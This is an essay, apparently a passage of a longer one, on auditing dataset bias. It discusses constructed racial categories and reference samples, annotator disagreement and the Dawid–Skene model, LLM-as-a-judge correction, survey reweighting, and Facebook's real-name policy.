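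Whether a racial label is valid depends on what the analyst wants to know. A researcher studying landlords who turn away applicants needs to know what race the landlords perceive the applicants to be. Self-identification matters more for a study of political representation, and skin tone for a test of whether a camera exposes faces properly. Liebler and colleagues note that 12% of adolescents in a large US study reported a different race when interviewed at home than at school. An analyst can ask which answer better predicts friendships at school, for example, without first deciding which was the teenager's real race.

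In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) object that researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, like a blood type, when it is a product of institutions and of how people treat one another. A column headed "race" omits the laws, housing policies and policing that gave the categories their importance. They recommend that researchers distinguish the dimensions of race, such as self-identification and the race others observe, and justify the one they use.

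This is good advice, and researchers can follow it and still compare a dataset with a reference. Hanna and colleagues want researchers to keep recording race, because otherwise nobody could document racial inequality. Their objection is strongest against an audit that stops once it finds that each group's share matches the reference. A hiring dataset may contain the right proportion of Black applicants and still record managers' unfair decisions to reject them.

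### Facts about constructed categories

Many philosophers who believe that race and gender are social constructions reject the radical argument's step from "people constructed this category" to "there is no fact about who belongs to it". People also invented marriage, and countries differ in which marriages they recognise, but there is a correct number of people who were legally married in France on a given day, and a survey that missed half of them would be wrong.

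Sally Haslanger, the best-known defender of this position, argues in *Gender and Race* (2000) that races and genders are real social groups. Very roughly, she holds that people form a race when others take their bodily features as signs of ancestry in some part of the world and treat them as subordinate or privileged for that reason. Whether a society treats people this way is a matter of fact, and its members may be mistaken about it.

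Haslanger's position supports the use of reference samples, but not necessarily the use of the census as one. If a person's race depends on how others treat her, the box she ticks is only evidence of her race, and can mislead. People who accept the position can also disagree about definitions. Jenkins (2016), in *Amelioration and Inclusion*, objects that Haslanger's definition of a woman leaves out trans women whom others do not treat as women. She argues that we need two concepts, one for the position society gives people and one for their own gender identity. A dataset could match its target population on one but not the other.

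Some philosophers hold that races don't exist, because the biological divisions people once believed in don't exist. Mallon (2006) argues in *"Race"* that these philosophers and their opponents agree about most of the underlying facts, including human genetics and the effects of discrimination, and differ mainly over how we should use the word "race". If so, an auditor doesn't have to settle whether races exist. The statement "3% of these subjects would tick 'Black' on the 2020 census form, compared with over 12% of US residents" is true or false either way.

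A defender of reference samples can therefore reply to the radical critic that a reference may be correct relative to a stated scheme, just as a length may be correct relative to a stated way of treating a table's rough edges. But being correct within a scheme doesn't show that the scheme was a good choice. For decades, federal statistics correctly reported how many people fell under a definition of "White" that included Egyptians and Iranians, and community groups objected to that definition rather than to the count.

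### Claims that survive a change of scheme

An analyst can find out how much the choice of classification scheme matters by repeating the comparison under every scheme reasonable for the purpose. If the group's share is below its reference share under all of them, and by enough to matter, the claim that the group is under-represented holds. If its share is below the reference under some schemes and above it under others, the claim is incomplete until the analyst names a scheme and defends it.

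The 2020 US census gives two shares for each race. One counts people who reported only that race, and the other adds those who also reported another:

| Race | Alone | Alone or in combination |
|---|---|---|
| White | 61.6% | 71.0% |
| Black | 12.4% | 14.2% |
| Asian | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.1% | 2.9% |

Suppose a dataset intended to match the US population has 2% Black and 2% American Indian subjects, and its documentation doesn't say whether each group includes people who reported several races or only those who reported one. Black subjects are under-represented by at least ten percentage points either way. American Indians are over-represented by almost a factor of two if the dataset counted only single-race answers, but under-represented by about a third if it also counted people who reported several races. A White share of 65% is just as ambiguous, because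 it is above the census share of residents who are White alone, and further above the 57.8% who are White alone and not Hispanic, but below the share who reported White alone or with another race.

IJB-A also has too few darker-skinned women if the software is meant for the whole world. No census records Fitzpatrick types, and the line between "lighter" and "darker" is open to dispute. But even if only a quarter of the world's people had darker skin, darker-skinned women would make up about 12% of the population, almost three times their share of the dataset. A quarter is a very cautious assumption, since Africa and India alone have more than a third of the world's people. For software meant only for the United States, the conclusion is less certain. Adience has 13.8% darker-skinned subjects, which could be slightly or far too low, depending on how many Hispanic and Asian Americans fall on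 the darker side of the line.

Claims about trends still hold if the classification scheme stays the same. According to Meguerditchian's figures, the Middle Eastern and North African population of the United States roughly quadrupled between 1980 and 2024 under both definitions. The increase since 2021 is less clear. It was 6% by ancestry alone and 13% under the wider definition, but the wider estimate first took account of people's race answers in 2024, so some of the extra growth may come from the change in method.

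Bias is hardest to measure for small groups with unclear boundaries, which are often the groups an audit is supposed to protect. A classification scheme can also hide a group's underrepresentation. If a census counts Middle Eastern people as White, a dataset that includes none of them can still match the census's White share exactly.

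## When people disagree about the label

Auditors can ask people their ethnicity, but someone has to judge whether a website comment is toxic. Developers pay people to do this, and competent people often disagree. A *contested label* is one on which they disagree for reasons other than carelessness. Developers usually take a vote and treat the winning label as ground truth.

### How labels become ground truth

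*Assessing biases, relaxing moralism* (Jaton, 2021) describes how somebody has to define a problem, collect data and label them before a program can learn anything. One of its examples is WIDER FACE, a collection of 32,203 photographs for research on face detection. One annotator drew a rectangle around each face, and two others checked the result. Each rectangle consists of four numbers for its position, width and height. A detector scores well if it produces similar numbers, so whatever the annotators decided about a half-hidden face becomes the correct answer.

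Jaton calls such labels "biases" because they come from outside the program and steer what it learns. Every learning program needs a bias in this harmless sense, and even perfectly accurate rectangles count as biases. He points out that programs that learn without labels still depend on them, because researchers usually test these programs against labelled data. Jaton, who spent 30 months working with AI teams, writes in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that ground-truth datasets carry the "sociocultural fingerprints" of the teams that made them.

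Labelling involves choosing a set of labels, choosing annotators, instructing them and combining their answers. Högberg and colleagues give an example of how much the set of labels matters. Researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74% of the time. They then labelled the same pixels with five broader types, and a newly trained model was right 92% of the time. Using broader types should improve accuracy somewhat, because confusing two of the original types no longer counts as a mistake if both belong to the same broad type. Whether five types are enough depends on what mission planners need to know to choose a landing site for a rover.

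The labels in a popular mushroom dataset come from a field guide. The dataset's maker classed mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous and didn't record which ones they were. That rule is sensible for people picking mushrooms to eat, but a model that correctly classes one of these mushrooms as edible is scored as wrong, and nobody can tell from the dataset how often this happens.

For ImageNet, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked whether pictures showed a given thing, and the makers kept a picture only if enough workers agreed. This rule removes mistakes, but it can also remove pictures that people in different places see differently. The finished dataset therefore looks less contested than the original set of pictures.

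Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Discipline and Label* that companies that order labels pass on their own definitions through the instructions, and annotators seldom get a chance to question those definitions. Many annotators live in poorer countries and label data about richer ones, using social categories they might not have chosen themselves.

People could have made all these choices differently, but the labels and categories they construct can still be wrong. For example, labelling a death cap "edible" is a mistake no matter who chose the two classes, because the mushroom is poisonous.

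### Three premises about annotators

Miceli and colleagues find three premises in much of the research on annotator bias:

1. Data should represent an absolute ground truth, and bias is a deviation from it.
2. Annotators have enough freedom to follow their own judgement, so they may deviate from that truth.
3. Their use of their own judgement is bad for the data.

Researchers can study annotator bias even if the first premise drops the word "absolute", because they can check whether annotators followed a stated definition. Miceli and colleagues cite work by Hube and colleagues, who tried to reduce the influence of crowdworkers' opinions on tasks such as judging whether a text expresses an opinion. If a worker calls a partisan sentence neutral because he agrees with it, he has misapplied the definition, and researchers are right to correct for this.

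Miceli and colleagues' objection to the second premise is more important. They studied data work in Argentina and Venezuela and argue that managers and clients decide in advance what counts as a correct label. The platform may ban crowdworkers who ignore the instructions. The client may therefore be the source of bias that seems to come from the workers. Researchers can test this by giving similar workers different instructions and measuring how much the labels change.

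Whether the third premise is true depends on the task. Annotators' personal interpretations are unwanted when they read a number plate, but a company that wants to know whether its users would find a joke offensive needs the annotators' own reactions.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to measure an annotator's errors without a gold standard, meaning a set of labels known to be correct. They were concerned with patient records, in which several observers may record different answers for the same patient.

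In their model, each item j has a hidden true class, and class c occurs with frequency p(c). Each annotator w has an error table. Its entry e_w(k, c) is the probability that w answers k when the true class is c. For comments, an annotator's table might look like this:

| Answer | Truly toxic | Truly not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| "Toxic" | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| "Not toxic" | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The model assumes that annotators make errors independently of one another once the true class is fixed. The probability of all the answers to item j is then

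Σ_c p(c) × Π_w e_w(y_jw, c),

where y_jw is annotator w's answer to item j, Σ_c means adding up over the classes, and Π_w means multiplying over the annotators. The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities over all items. The best estimates are the frequencies and error tables that make the likelihood as high as possible.

It would be easy to calculate the error tables if we knew the true classes, and easy to estimate the classes if we knew the tables. Since we know neither, the method alternates between them:

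1. For each item, start with the share of annotators who chose a class as the probability that the item belongs to it.
2. Estimate p(c) as the average probability of class c over all items. Estimate e_w(k, c) as the share of class-c items to which w answered k, counting each item in proportion to its probability of belonging to c.
3. Recalculate each item's probabilities. The probability of class c is p(c) × Π_w e_w(y_jw, c), divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes.
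4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene call this procedure "slow but sure". It always leads to estimates that no small change would improve, but a different starting point may lead to different estimates.

Suppose that 20% of comments are toxic and that Ben and Carla both have the error table above. Ana is much better, and says "toxic" for 95% of toxic comments and only 2% of others. Ana calls a comment toxic, and Ben and Carla disagree. A majority vote makes it not toxic. The model compares

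0.2 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0304 for toxic, and
0.8 × 0.02 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0078 for not toxic.

The probability that the comment is toxic is 0.0304/0.0382, or about 80%, so Ana outweighs the other two.

The tables also show the direction of each annotator's errors. Ben and Carla miss 40% of toxic comments and wrongly label 30% of the others as toxic. A researcher could find this out by checking their answers against a gold standard, but without one, the only evidence is where the annotators agree and disagree. The likelihood stays the same if the names of the two classes are swapped throughout, so it can't show which class is toxic. The method settles that by starting from the votes, which works only if most annotators are usually right.

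The assumption of independent errors is also strong. Suppose that half of all comments are toxic, three annotators are each right 80% of the time, and all three call a comment toxic. If their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or more than 98%. But if they learned from the same misleading instructions and always make the same mistakes, three answers give no more evidence than one, and the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. The model can't detect an error that all annotators share, just as a pool of search engines can't reveal a fault they all have.

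### How the panel decides who is biased

The model also assumes that every item has one true class. Suppose that raters in group A always call a certain kind of joke toxic, while raters in group B do so one time in five. A company can hire two different panels:

| Panel | Raters who say "toxic" | Majority label | Who looks biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 from A, 5 from B | 5 + 1 = 6 of 10 | Toxic | Group B |
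| 5 from A, 10 from B | 5 + 2 = 7 of 15 | Not toxic | Group A |

With ten raters, group B seems to miss most of the toxic jokes, but with fifteen, group A seems to condemn harmless ones, even though the jokes are the same and nobody has changed their mind.

The Dawid–Skene model doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the panel rates 100 comments. Everyone calls 40 of them toxic, nobody calls another 40 toxic, and the remaining 20 are the contested jokes. Every group A rater calls all the jokes toxic. Exactly one in five group B raters objects to each joke, and each of them objects to four jokes in total. With ten raters, the procedure above labels 60 comments toxic and estimates that each group B rater misses 16 of them, or 27%. With fifteen, it labels 40 toxic and estimates that each group A rater wrongly calls 20 of the other 60 toxic, or 33%.

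The model has only two classes, so it must put the jokes in one of them. It also assumes that the members of a group answer independently, although they agree about the jokes because they share a point of view. If a researcher added a third hidden class, the model would put the jokes there and fit the answers much better. That would be a useful discovery, but it wouldn't show whether the jokes are toxic.

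Newer methods can have the same limitation. Developers now often use one language model to judge another's answers, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for the judge's mistakes. Let q₁ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and q₀ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share p of all answers, the true share of correct answers is

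θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.7 and the judge accepts 60% of the answers, the share of all answers that are correct is (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 50%. The same judge understates the score of any system that is right more than 75% of the time, so the correction raises that system's score.

Researchers estimate q₁ and q₀ by comparing the judge with human labels. Lee and colleagues assume in a footnote that the humans agree or that a rule fixed in advance has settled their disagreements. If a company used the formula to estimate the share of toxic comments, the corrected share would be 60% with human labels from the panel of ten and 40% with labels from the panel of fifteen. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the company still has to explain its choice of panel.

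### Dermatologists looking at photographs

Toxicity is partly a matter of values, so it's unsurprising that people disagree about it. Whether a patient has skin cancer is a matter of fact, which a biopsy can often settle. But the ground truth for many medical programs comes from doctors who have seen only photographs.

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) studies a dataset with 419 skin conditions. It distinguishes *annotation uncertainty*, which comes from the doctors and the labelling process, from *inherent uncertainty*, which arises because the picture doesn't contain enough information. Better training or more doctors can reduce annotation uncertainty but generally can't remove inherent uncertainty.

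In one case, six dermatologists each gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The usual way to combine such lists gives a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third place. If tied conditions get full points, hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, scores 3.5 and melanoma, a dangerous cancer, scores 3.33. Hemangioma becomes the ground truth, even though five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma and only four listed hemangioma.

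A program that named hemangioma among its three best guesses but left out melanoma would be scored as correct on this case. Stutz and colleagues instead drew many sets of probabilities for the possible conditions, each consistent with the dermatologists' lists, and checked how often the program's guesses included the most likely condition in each set. One program that named hemangioma but not melanoma succeeded in 70% of the draws under one statistical model and 52% under another. A program that named both conditions succeeded in at least 99% of the draws under either model.

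The top diagnosis was significantly uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases in the dataset, and a program's accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on which draw served as the truth, enough to change which of two similar programs looks better. The risk level often matters more than the exact diagnosis when advising a patient, but grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty and still left many cases unclear. By contrast, Stutz and colleagues found only 178 test pictures whose label was less than 99% certain in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles with about 50 annotators per picture.

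The amount of uncertainty the researchers found depends on how much they trusted the dermatologists. They had no good way to measure how reliable the dermatologists were, so they repeated the analysis with different levels of trust. They also assumed that the dermatologists' judgements were independent. If the dermatologists had all learned to overlook the same warning sign, their judgements would agree more than independent ones would, and the method would understate the uncertainty.

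Voted labels can also make a program's stated confidence misleading. Conformal prediction produces a set of possible diagnoses that should contain the right one in a chosen share of cases. Stutz et al. (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, set this share to 72% using voted labels. The sets fell short by 10% on average when measured against the individual experts' diagnoses. Using the experts' full range of answers closed the gap.

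When experts disagree a lot, even an expert can't score well. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that an expert may then score no better than someone who labels at random. Suppose each medical question has two possible answers, and the one that most of a large group of experts choose counts as correct. If 90% of experts choose the majority answer, a typical expert scores 90% and a coin toss scores 50%. If only 55% do, the expert scores 55%, barely better than the coin. A program that also scores 55% on such questions may be as good as the experts or may know nothing about medicine.

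Researchers can study disagreement about a label only if they know who gave which answer. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares AI models with individual dermatologists on 318 cases that three dermatologists had reviewed. The public dataset merges the three dermatologists' diagnoses into a single list and has no column identifying who gave each one, so the researchers had to reconstruct the individual opinions from the confidence scores. Each dermatologist listed diagnoses from most to least confident, so a rise in confidence must mark the start of another dermatologist's list. But if one dermatologist's scores end at 3 and the next one's begin at 3 or lower, the scores don't show where the second list starts.

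### Questions with several defensible answers

Annotators may also disagree because the form allows only one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this "forced choice" with a "response set", in which annotators tick every answer they consider reasonable.

Suppose 100 people rate a comment. Forty think only "toxic" is a reasonable label, 20 think only "not toxic" is, and 40 think both are. If the last 40 all choose "not toxic" when forced to pick one, the comment gets 40 votes for "toxic" and 60 for "not toxic". If they all choose "toxic", it gets 80 votes for "toxic" and 20 for "not toxic". The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, and the votes differ only because of how those 40 choose between two labels they consider reasonable.

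Guerdan and colleagues express this as

O = F(Eθ).

Here θ contains the shares of raters who hold each view after careful reflection (0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 in the example). E is a table of lapses, such as overlooking a reasonable answer. F is a table of how people choose when they consider several answers reasonable, and O contains the votes the researcher sees. The researcher can't work out θ from the votes alone, because a result of 60 to 40 could mean that everyone has a firm view, or that 40 people are undecided and split evenly.

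This matters when developers choose a language model as a judge. A model may agree with people about which answers are reasonable but look inaccurate because it breaks ties differently. Another may match the forced choices by luck. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports tests of nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, judges chosen by their agreement with forced choices performed 31% worse than those chosen with response sets, though the gap was typically smaller. The paper's theory assumes that lapses are equally common among all raters, so it can't distinguish a careless group from one with different opinions.

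### A review of 346 papers

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed research on data annotation published between 2020 and 2025. They conclude that developers too often treat annotators as "noisy sensors" whose readings can be averaged, and that majority votes silence minorities. They also report that people increasingly check machine-proposed labels instead of producing their own, and that annotators tend to accept a plausible suggestion.

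The review cites a study in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury altered 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic. The choice of raters therefore matters, but it made no difference to the other 86% of decisions. Another study it cites found that annotators were more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. The review also cites work on conflict zones by Abdelkadir and colleagues (2025), in which disagreement about hate speech reached 71%. That figure doesn't separate disagreement between groups from disagreement within them.

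The review is good evidence that many researchers have found problems with majority votes, but it doesn't show how common the problems are. Munir and colleagues looked for themes in the papers and did not combine the papers' results statistically. They used keywords to narrow 30,897 papers from seven conferences to 3,043. A paper could be kept for terms such as "epistemic justice" and "perspectivist", which favours authors who already share the critics' concerns, or for terms such as "label noise" and "Dawid–Skene", which favour the other side. Further screening left 346 papers, of which 187 came from CHI and CSCW, two conferences on how people use computers. Only 18 came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that supplied more than half of the original papers but whose papers had to pass a stricter keyword filter.

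The review covers English-language conferences and leaves out journals, as Munir and colleagues acknowledge. It also isn't fully independent of the earlier critique, because Julian Posada co-wrote both.

The reviewers chose which papers to examine in full by requiring two of three people to agree, and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. This was reasonable because they had written criteria and needed a list. A vote does less harm when people apply a shared rule than when they disagree about what the rule should be.

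### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can publish the *label distribution*, the share of raters who chose each answer, instead of the winning label. This distinguishes a joke that six of ten raters call toxic from a threat that all ten call toxic. Developers can train a program to predict these shares, and users can see which cases are contested.

But a distribution of opinion needs a reference population of its own. In the example with two groups, the share who say "toxic" is 60% on one panel and 47% on the other. Neither figure is an estimate of public opinion unless the panel resembles the public. If group A makes up a share a of some population, the share of that population who would call the joke toxic is

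a + 0.2 × (1 − a).

If group A makes up 30% of the population, 44% of people call the joke toxic. If it makes up half, 60% do. A majority calls the joke toxic only if A makes up more than 37.5%. So the developer has to name a target population, such as the users of one forum, the adults of a country or the people the joke is about. Someone who thinks the targets of a joke should count for more than bystanders is proposing a normative reference and has to defend it as one.

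Reporting by group avoids some of this difficulty. The rates are 100% for group A and 20% for group B whichever panel the company hires, and readers can apply weights that suit their own purpose. However, reporting by group takes more raters, because if one in five people in group B objects to a joke, a random sample of five members will contain no objector about a third of the time. The groups must also be the right ones. Sorting raters by race or gender brings back the problems of social categories, and the important difference may be something else, such as whether a rater knows the joke's dialect.

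A third approach is to model the annotators individually. In "jury learning", a program learns to predict how each annotator would label a new comment, and the developer specifies the make-up of a jury. This makes the choice of population explicit and easy to change. But if the training data contain only three people from some group, the predictions for jurors from that group are little more than guesses. Munir and colleagues also warn against treating demographic groups as a substitute for experience of the subject.

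With any of these methods, a website still has to decide whether to delete the joke or leave it up. If 44% of its users would call the joke toxic, the website would delete it under a rule that removes anything over 40% but keep it under a rule that requires a majority. Guerdan and colleagues call such a cutoff a policy decision, and the website would still have to make it after collecting more ratings.

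### Telling error from real disagreement

Some disagreement among raters is error, though critics of the single label sometimes write as if all of it were informative. Raters get tired, press the wrong button or click at random to finish sooner. If 5% of raters pick an answer by mistake, a label distribution will show 5% support for an answer that nobody believes.

Showing raters the same comment again, after enough time for them to forget their first answer, can help distinguish stable disagreement from inconsistent answers. Suppose each rater in group B has a 20% chance of calling a joke "toxic" on each occasion. Their two answers will match in 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of cases. If instead one-fifth of the raters always object and the others never do, the answers will match every time. Both possibilities produce the same 20% on the first round, but only the second shows a stable difference of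 opinion. A consistent answer can still be wrong if the rater misunderstands what "toxic" means.

Researchers should ask raters for their reasons. A rater who misread a comment will usually admit it once someone points it out, but one who understood the comment and considers it insulting will not change the label for that reason. Mixing in questions with checkable answers helps identify raters who don't read the comments at all. Removing raters because they often disagree with the majority is much riskier, since it also removes attentive people with unusual opinions.

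Giving raters what the task left out can show why they disagreed. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where raters lack the context to tell what a speaker meant, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. If raters agree once they see the rest of the conversation, the original comment was ambiguous, and if they agree once they get a more precise definition, the concept was vague. Agreement reached through a new definition shows that raters can apply it, but not that it is a good one. By contrast, dermatologists who agree after seeing a biopsy had lacked information, and the biopsy gives a reason to prefer one of their original answers.

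If two groups still disagree when they have the context, a clear definition and time to think, and each can explain its answer, calling either group's answers noise makes little sense. If they are diagnosing a disease, at least one group is wrong, even if no one yet knows which. But there may be nothing further to discover when they are judging a joke, and a developer who calls one group biased should say which standard its members have failed to meet.

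Agreement among annotators deserves the same scrutiny as disagreement. Munir and colleagues describe annotators who guess what the client wants to hear because they fear losing their pay. Unanimous labels may then show only that the client's instructions were clear. The client could check by telling some of the annotators that their pay doesn't depend on matching anyone else, and seeing whether they still agree.

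## Correcting, reporting or rejecting: what to do about a gap

If a gap remains after an analyst has checked the reference, the categories and the labels, they can correct the data, report the gap without correcting it, or decide that better data would not solve the problem.

### Reweighting

The easiest correction is reweighting, which counts some people more than others. Each group's weight is its share of the reference divided by its share of the working sample (Junker, 2012, *Post-Stratification Challenges*).

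Suppose the developer with 1,000 voice recordings also asked the speakers whether they would let a voice assistant make phone calls for them:

| Age group | Working sample | Reference | Weight | Said "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 50% | 30% | 30/50 = 0.6 | 80% |
| 35 to 64 | 40% | 50% | 50/40 = 1.25 | 60% |
| 65 and over | 10% | 20% | 20/10 = 2 | 40% |

Without weights, the share who said "yes" is 0.5 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 68%. Multiplying each group's share of the sample by its weight gives its share of the reference, so the weighted figure is 0.3 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 62%.

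The correction loses some precision. The 100 older speakers now count as 200, so if they happen to be unusual, they distort the result more. By a standard approximation, the weighted sample is as precise as (Σw)²/Σw² equally weighted answers, where w is each person's weight. Here that is 1,000²/1,205, or about 830. Pollsters report the same loss as a *design effect*, here 1,000/830 ≈ 1.2. Marquette Law School (2024) reported a design effect of 1.7 for a poll it ran that summer, which makes the margin of error about 30% wider than for a simple random sample of the same size.

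### What weights cannot repair

Reweighting by age works only if, within each age group, the people who took part would answer like those who didn't. Bit by Bit's *3.4.2 Non-probability samples* gives the example of a survey about volunteering. People who volunteer are more likely to agree to be surveyed, so the survey overestimates volunteering even after reweighting.

The remaining error can be large. Suppose that at every age, people who would say "yes" were twice as likely to join the developer's sample as people who would say "no". The true rates would then be about 67%, 43% and 25%, and the rate for all adults about 46%. Reweighting lowers the estimate from 68% to 62%, removing only six of the nearly 22 points of error. This kind of selection is a likely reason the big vaccination surveys stayed wrong after weighting.

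Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* used over 30,000 interviews from 2016 with people who had volunteered for online panels, and compared their answers to 24 questions with results from high-quality federal surveys. The average error was 8.4 percentage points before weighting, and none of the weighting methods tested brought it below 6. The choice of variables mattered more than the choice of method. On questions about political engagement, the average error was 22.3 points before weighting. Weighting on demographic variables such as age, sex and education cut it by only 2.9 points, but adding variables such as party and voter registration brought it down to 10.6.

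Adjusting for the right variables can produce a good estimate even from a very unrepresentative sample. Bit by Bit describes how Wang and colleagues forecast the 2012 US presidential election from a survey of Xbox users, of whom 93% were men and 65% were under 30. The raw answers pointed to a clear win for Mitt Romney. The researchers divided the electorate into 176,256 groups by characteristics that included party and previous vote, used a statistical model to estimate support for Barack Obama in each, and weighted the estimates by each group's share of the electorate. The adjusted forecast was more accurate than an average of conventional polls. But elections are an easy case, because pollsters have studied them for almost a century and can check their forecasts against the results.

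Finer groups make it more plausible that the people in each are alike, but leave fewer people in each. Junker imagines a survey of 100 students grouped by year of study and school, with five years and seven schools. Some of the 35 groups will probably be empty, and the formula for their weights then divides by zero. Wang's team had fewer than two participants per group on average, so their model had to borrow information from similar groups. Analysts who do this assume that the missing people resemble those in similar groups.

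If the reference is wrong, reweighting can make an estimate less accurate. Suppose the true age shares are 45%, 42.5% and 12.5%, so that the correct answer to the developer's question is 66.5%. The unweighted figure is then off by 1.5 points and the reweighted one by 4.5.

Pollsters face this problem whenever they weight by party. Gallup found Democrats three points ahead in party affiliation in August 2024 and Republicans five points ahead in September, according to Good Authority's *Pollsters are weighting surveys differently in 2024* (2024). In *Poll results depend on pollster choices as much as voters' decisions*, Clinton (2024) applied several defensible sets of weights to a single poll. Kamala Harris led by 6.0 points in the raw data, and by 9.0, 3.9 or 0.9 points depending on the weights.

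If many pollsters choose the same reference, their results will agree for that reason alone. The COVID States Project's *A few more thoughts on weighting* suggests that this happened with polls weighted by how respondents said they had voted before.

Weights also can't fix a wrong category. If the census counts Middle Eastern people as White and the developer recorded none of them, no weight on White speakers will add Persian accents to the data. Weights don't correct false answers either. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) notes that methods for making volunteer samples more representative assume accurate responses, although such surveys contain a lot of measurement error.

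### Collecting more data

More data from the same source is rarely worth the money. Pew Research Center found the same average error, 6.3 points, in samples of 2,000 and 8,000 when both were weighted the same way.

Targeted recruitment works better. To match the census without discarding anyone, the developer needs about 433 more speakers aged 35 to 64 and 233 more aged 65 or over. The software would then have 333 older voices to learn from, whereas reweighting counts the same 100 twice. But if the new recruits all come from one computer club for pensioners, the developer has replaced one kind of selection with another. Following up with people who ignored the first invitation is slower but deals more directly with selection within age groups.

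Högberg and colleagues accept that more data may help a model work in more settings, but they say it can't remove the choices behind the data.

### Facebook's real names

Miceli and colleagues object that correcting the data often addresses the wrong problem. Their main example is Facebook's suspension of Indigenous users under its real-name policy. Someone who blames biased data would add more Indigenous names to it. That might save some accounts, but it would not settle what a real name is, who gets to decide, or whether Facebook needs the policy at all.

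The details of the case support them, although they attribute the suspensions to an algorithm and Facebook gave a different account. For *How White Separatists Disable Native American Facebook Accounts*, Bogado (2015) interviewed 42 Native users and put their complaints to Facebook. A spokesperson told her that the company relied on reports from other users, and that employees then checked people's documents. On a white separatist group's Facebook page, a user called Pale Horse boasted of targeting the writer Dana Lone Hill, whose account Facebook had disabled. Chase Iron Eyes, a lawyer, says he sent in his tribal identity card twice without getting his account back.

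Software was probably partly responsible, because Dezbah Bahee says the sign-up program rejected her first name as a nickname, though it is on her birth certificate. A better collection of names might have helped her, but it would not have stopped malicious reports or made Facebook's staff accept a tribal card.

Facebook also used a measured gap to defend its policy. Campaigners wanted it to allow pseudonyms in some circumstances. Schultz (2015), who worked at the company, replied that people using names other than their own were eight times more likely to commit abuse than the rest of the community. The figure came from profiles that other users had reported, which are a selected sample. Suppose 2% of users are abusive whatever name they use, and people report half of the abusive profiles and 1% of the others. About half of the reported profiles will then be abusive, 25 times the rate in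 the whole community, even though pseudonyms make no difference. Schultz's letter doesn't give enough detail to tell how much of the eightfold difference arose this way.

In December 2015, Facebook announced in *Community Support FYI* (Osofsky and Gage, 2015) that its policy on names "is not changing", but that people who reported a name would have to give more information and users whose names were challenged could explain their circumstances. Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* still requires people to use the name they go by in everyday life. Engadget's *Meta is bringing usernames to Facebook Groups* reports that in November 2025 the company let members of Facebook Groups post under nicknames if the group's administrators agree. This relaxed the rule a little without requiring better data.

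### When better data could do harm

Miceli and colleagues argue that correcting face recognition data may make matters worse. They ask where developers would get the "missing faces", under what conditions, and who would classify them. Accurate recognition is also dangerous when an oppressive government uses it. Black and Brown people have long been targets of surveillance and police violence, so software that recognises them more reliably could add to the injustice.

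They also borrow a charge from Powles and Nissenbaum, who call the focus on bias "a seductive diversion". The charge is that researchers hear both that they can remove bias from their systems and that society itself is biased, so they work on a puzzle they can never finish. Meanwhile, nobody asks whether to build the system. Zajko (2020), a sociologist, makes the milder complaint in *Conservative AI and social inequality* that much of what AI researchers call bias is inequality, for which his field already has more specific terms and theories.

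The best reply is that people have used measured gaps to expose harms that companies had not disclosed, as in the 2018 face-analysis study. Leaving a system inaccurate also does not protect people who depend on it for their income. *Correcting Bias in A.I.* (Silk, 2022) describes a protest by Uber drivers against the company's identity checks. The software failed to recognise many Black drivers, who then couldn't work.

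An analysis of power also needs figures. Miceli and colleagues cite the number of Indigenous users who lost their accounts, the error rates of face software, and the $1.80 an hour that Argentine data workers earned. To show that a policy falls mainly on one group, researchers have to count that group and compare it with others. The weakness in Facebook's eightfold figure is also a selection problem, which takes statistics to detect.

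The charge of diversion is partly a claim that work on bias takes researchers' time away from other questions, and Miceli and colleagues give little evidence for that claim. They themselves quote Timnit Gebru, co-author of the 2018 study, who says the problem also includes who has data and who has access to models. They don't reject work on bias, either. They write that biased data is "undoubtedly one issue to consider", that removing bias sometimes reduces harm, and that researchers who study bias and those who study power should cooperate.

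The two approaches mostly address different questions. A reference sample can show whether a dataset has too few older or darker-skinned people for a stated purpose, but not whether the purpose is a good one. One way to find out which question matters in a dispute is to imagine that the gap has closed and ask what people would still complain about. Drivers who had been locked out of Uber could work if its software recognised every driver, although some might still dislike the checks. But a person who needs a pseudonym to hide from a violent ex-partner would be no better off if Facebook's software recognised every Indigenous name.

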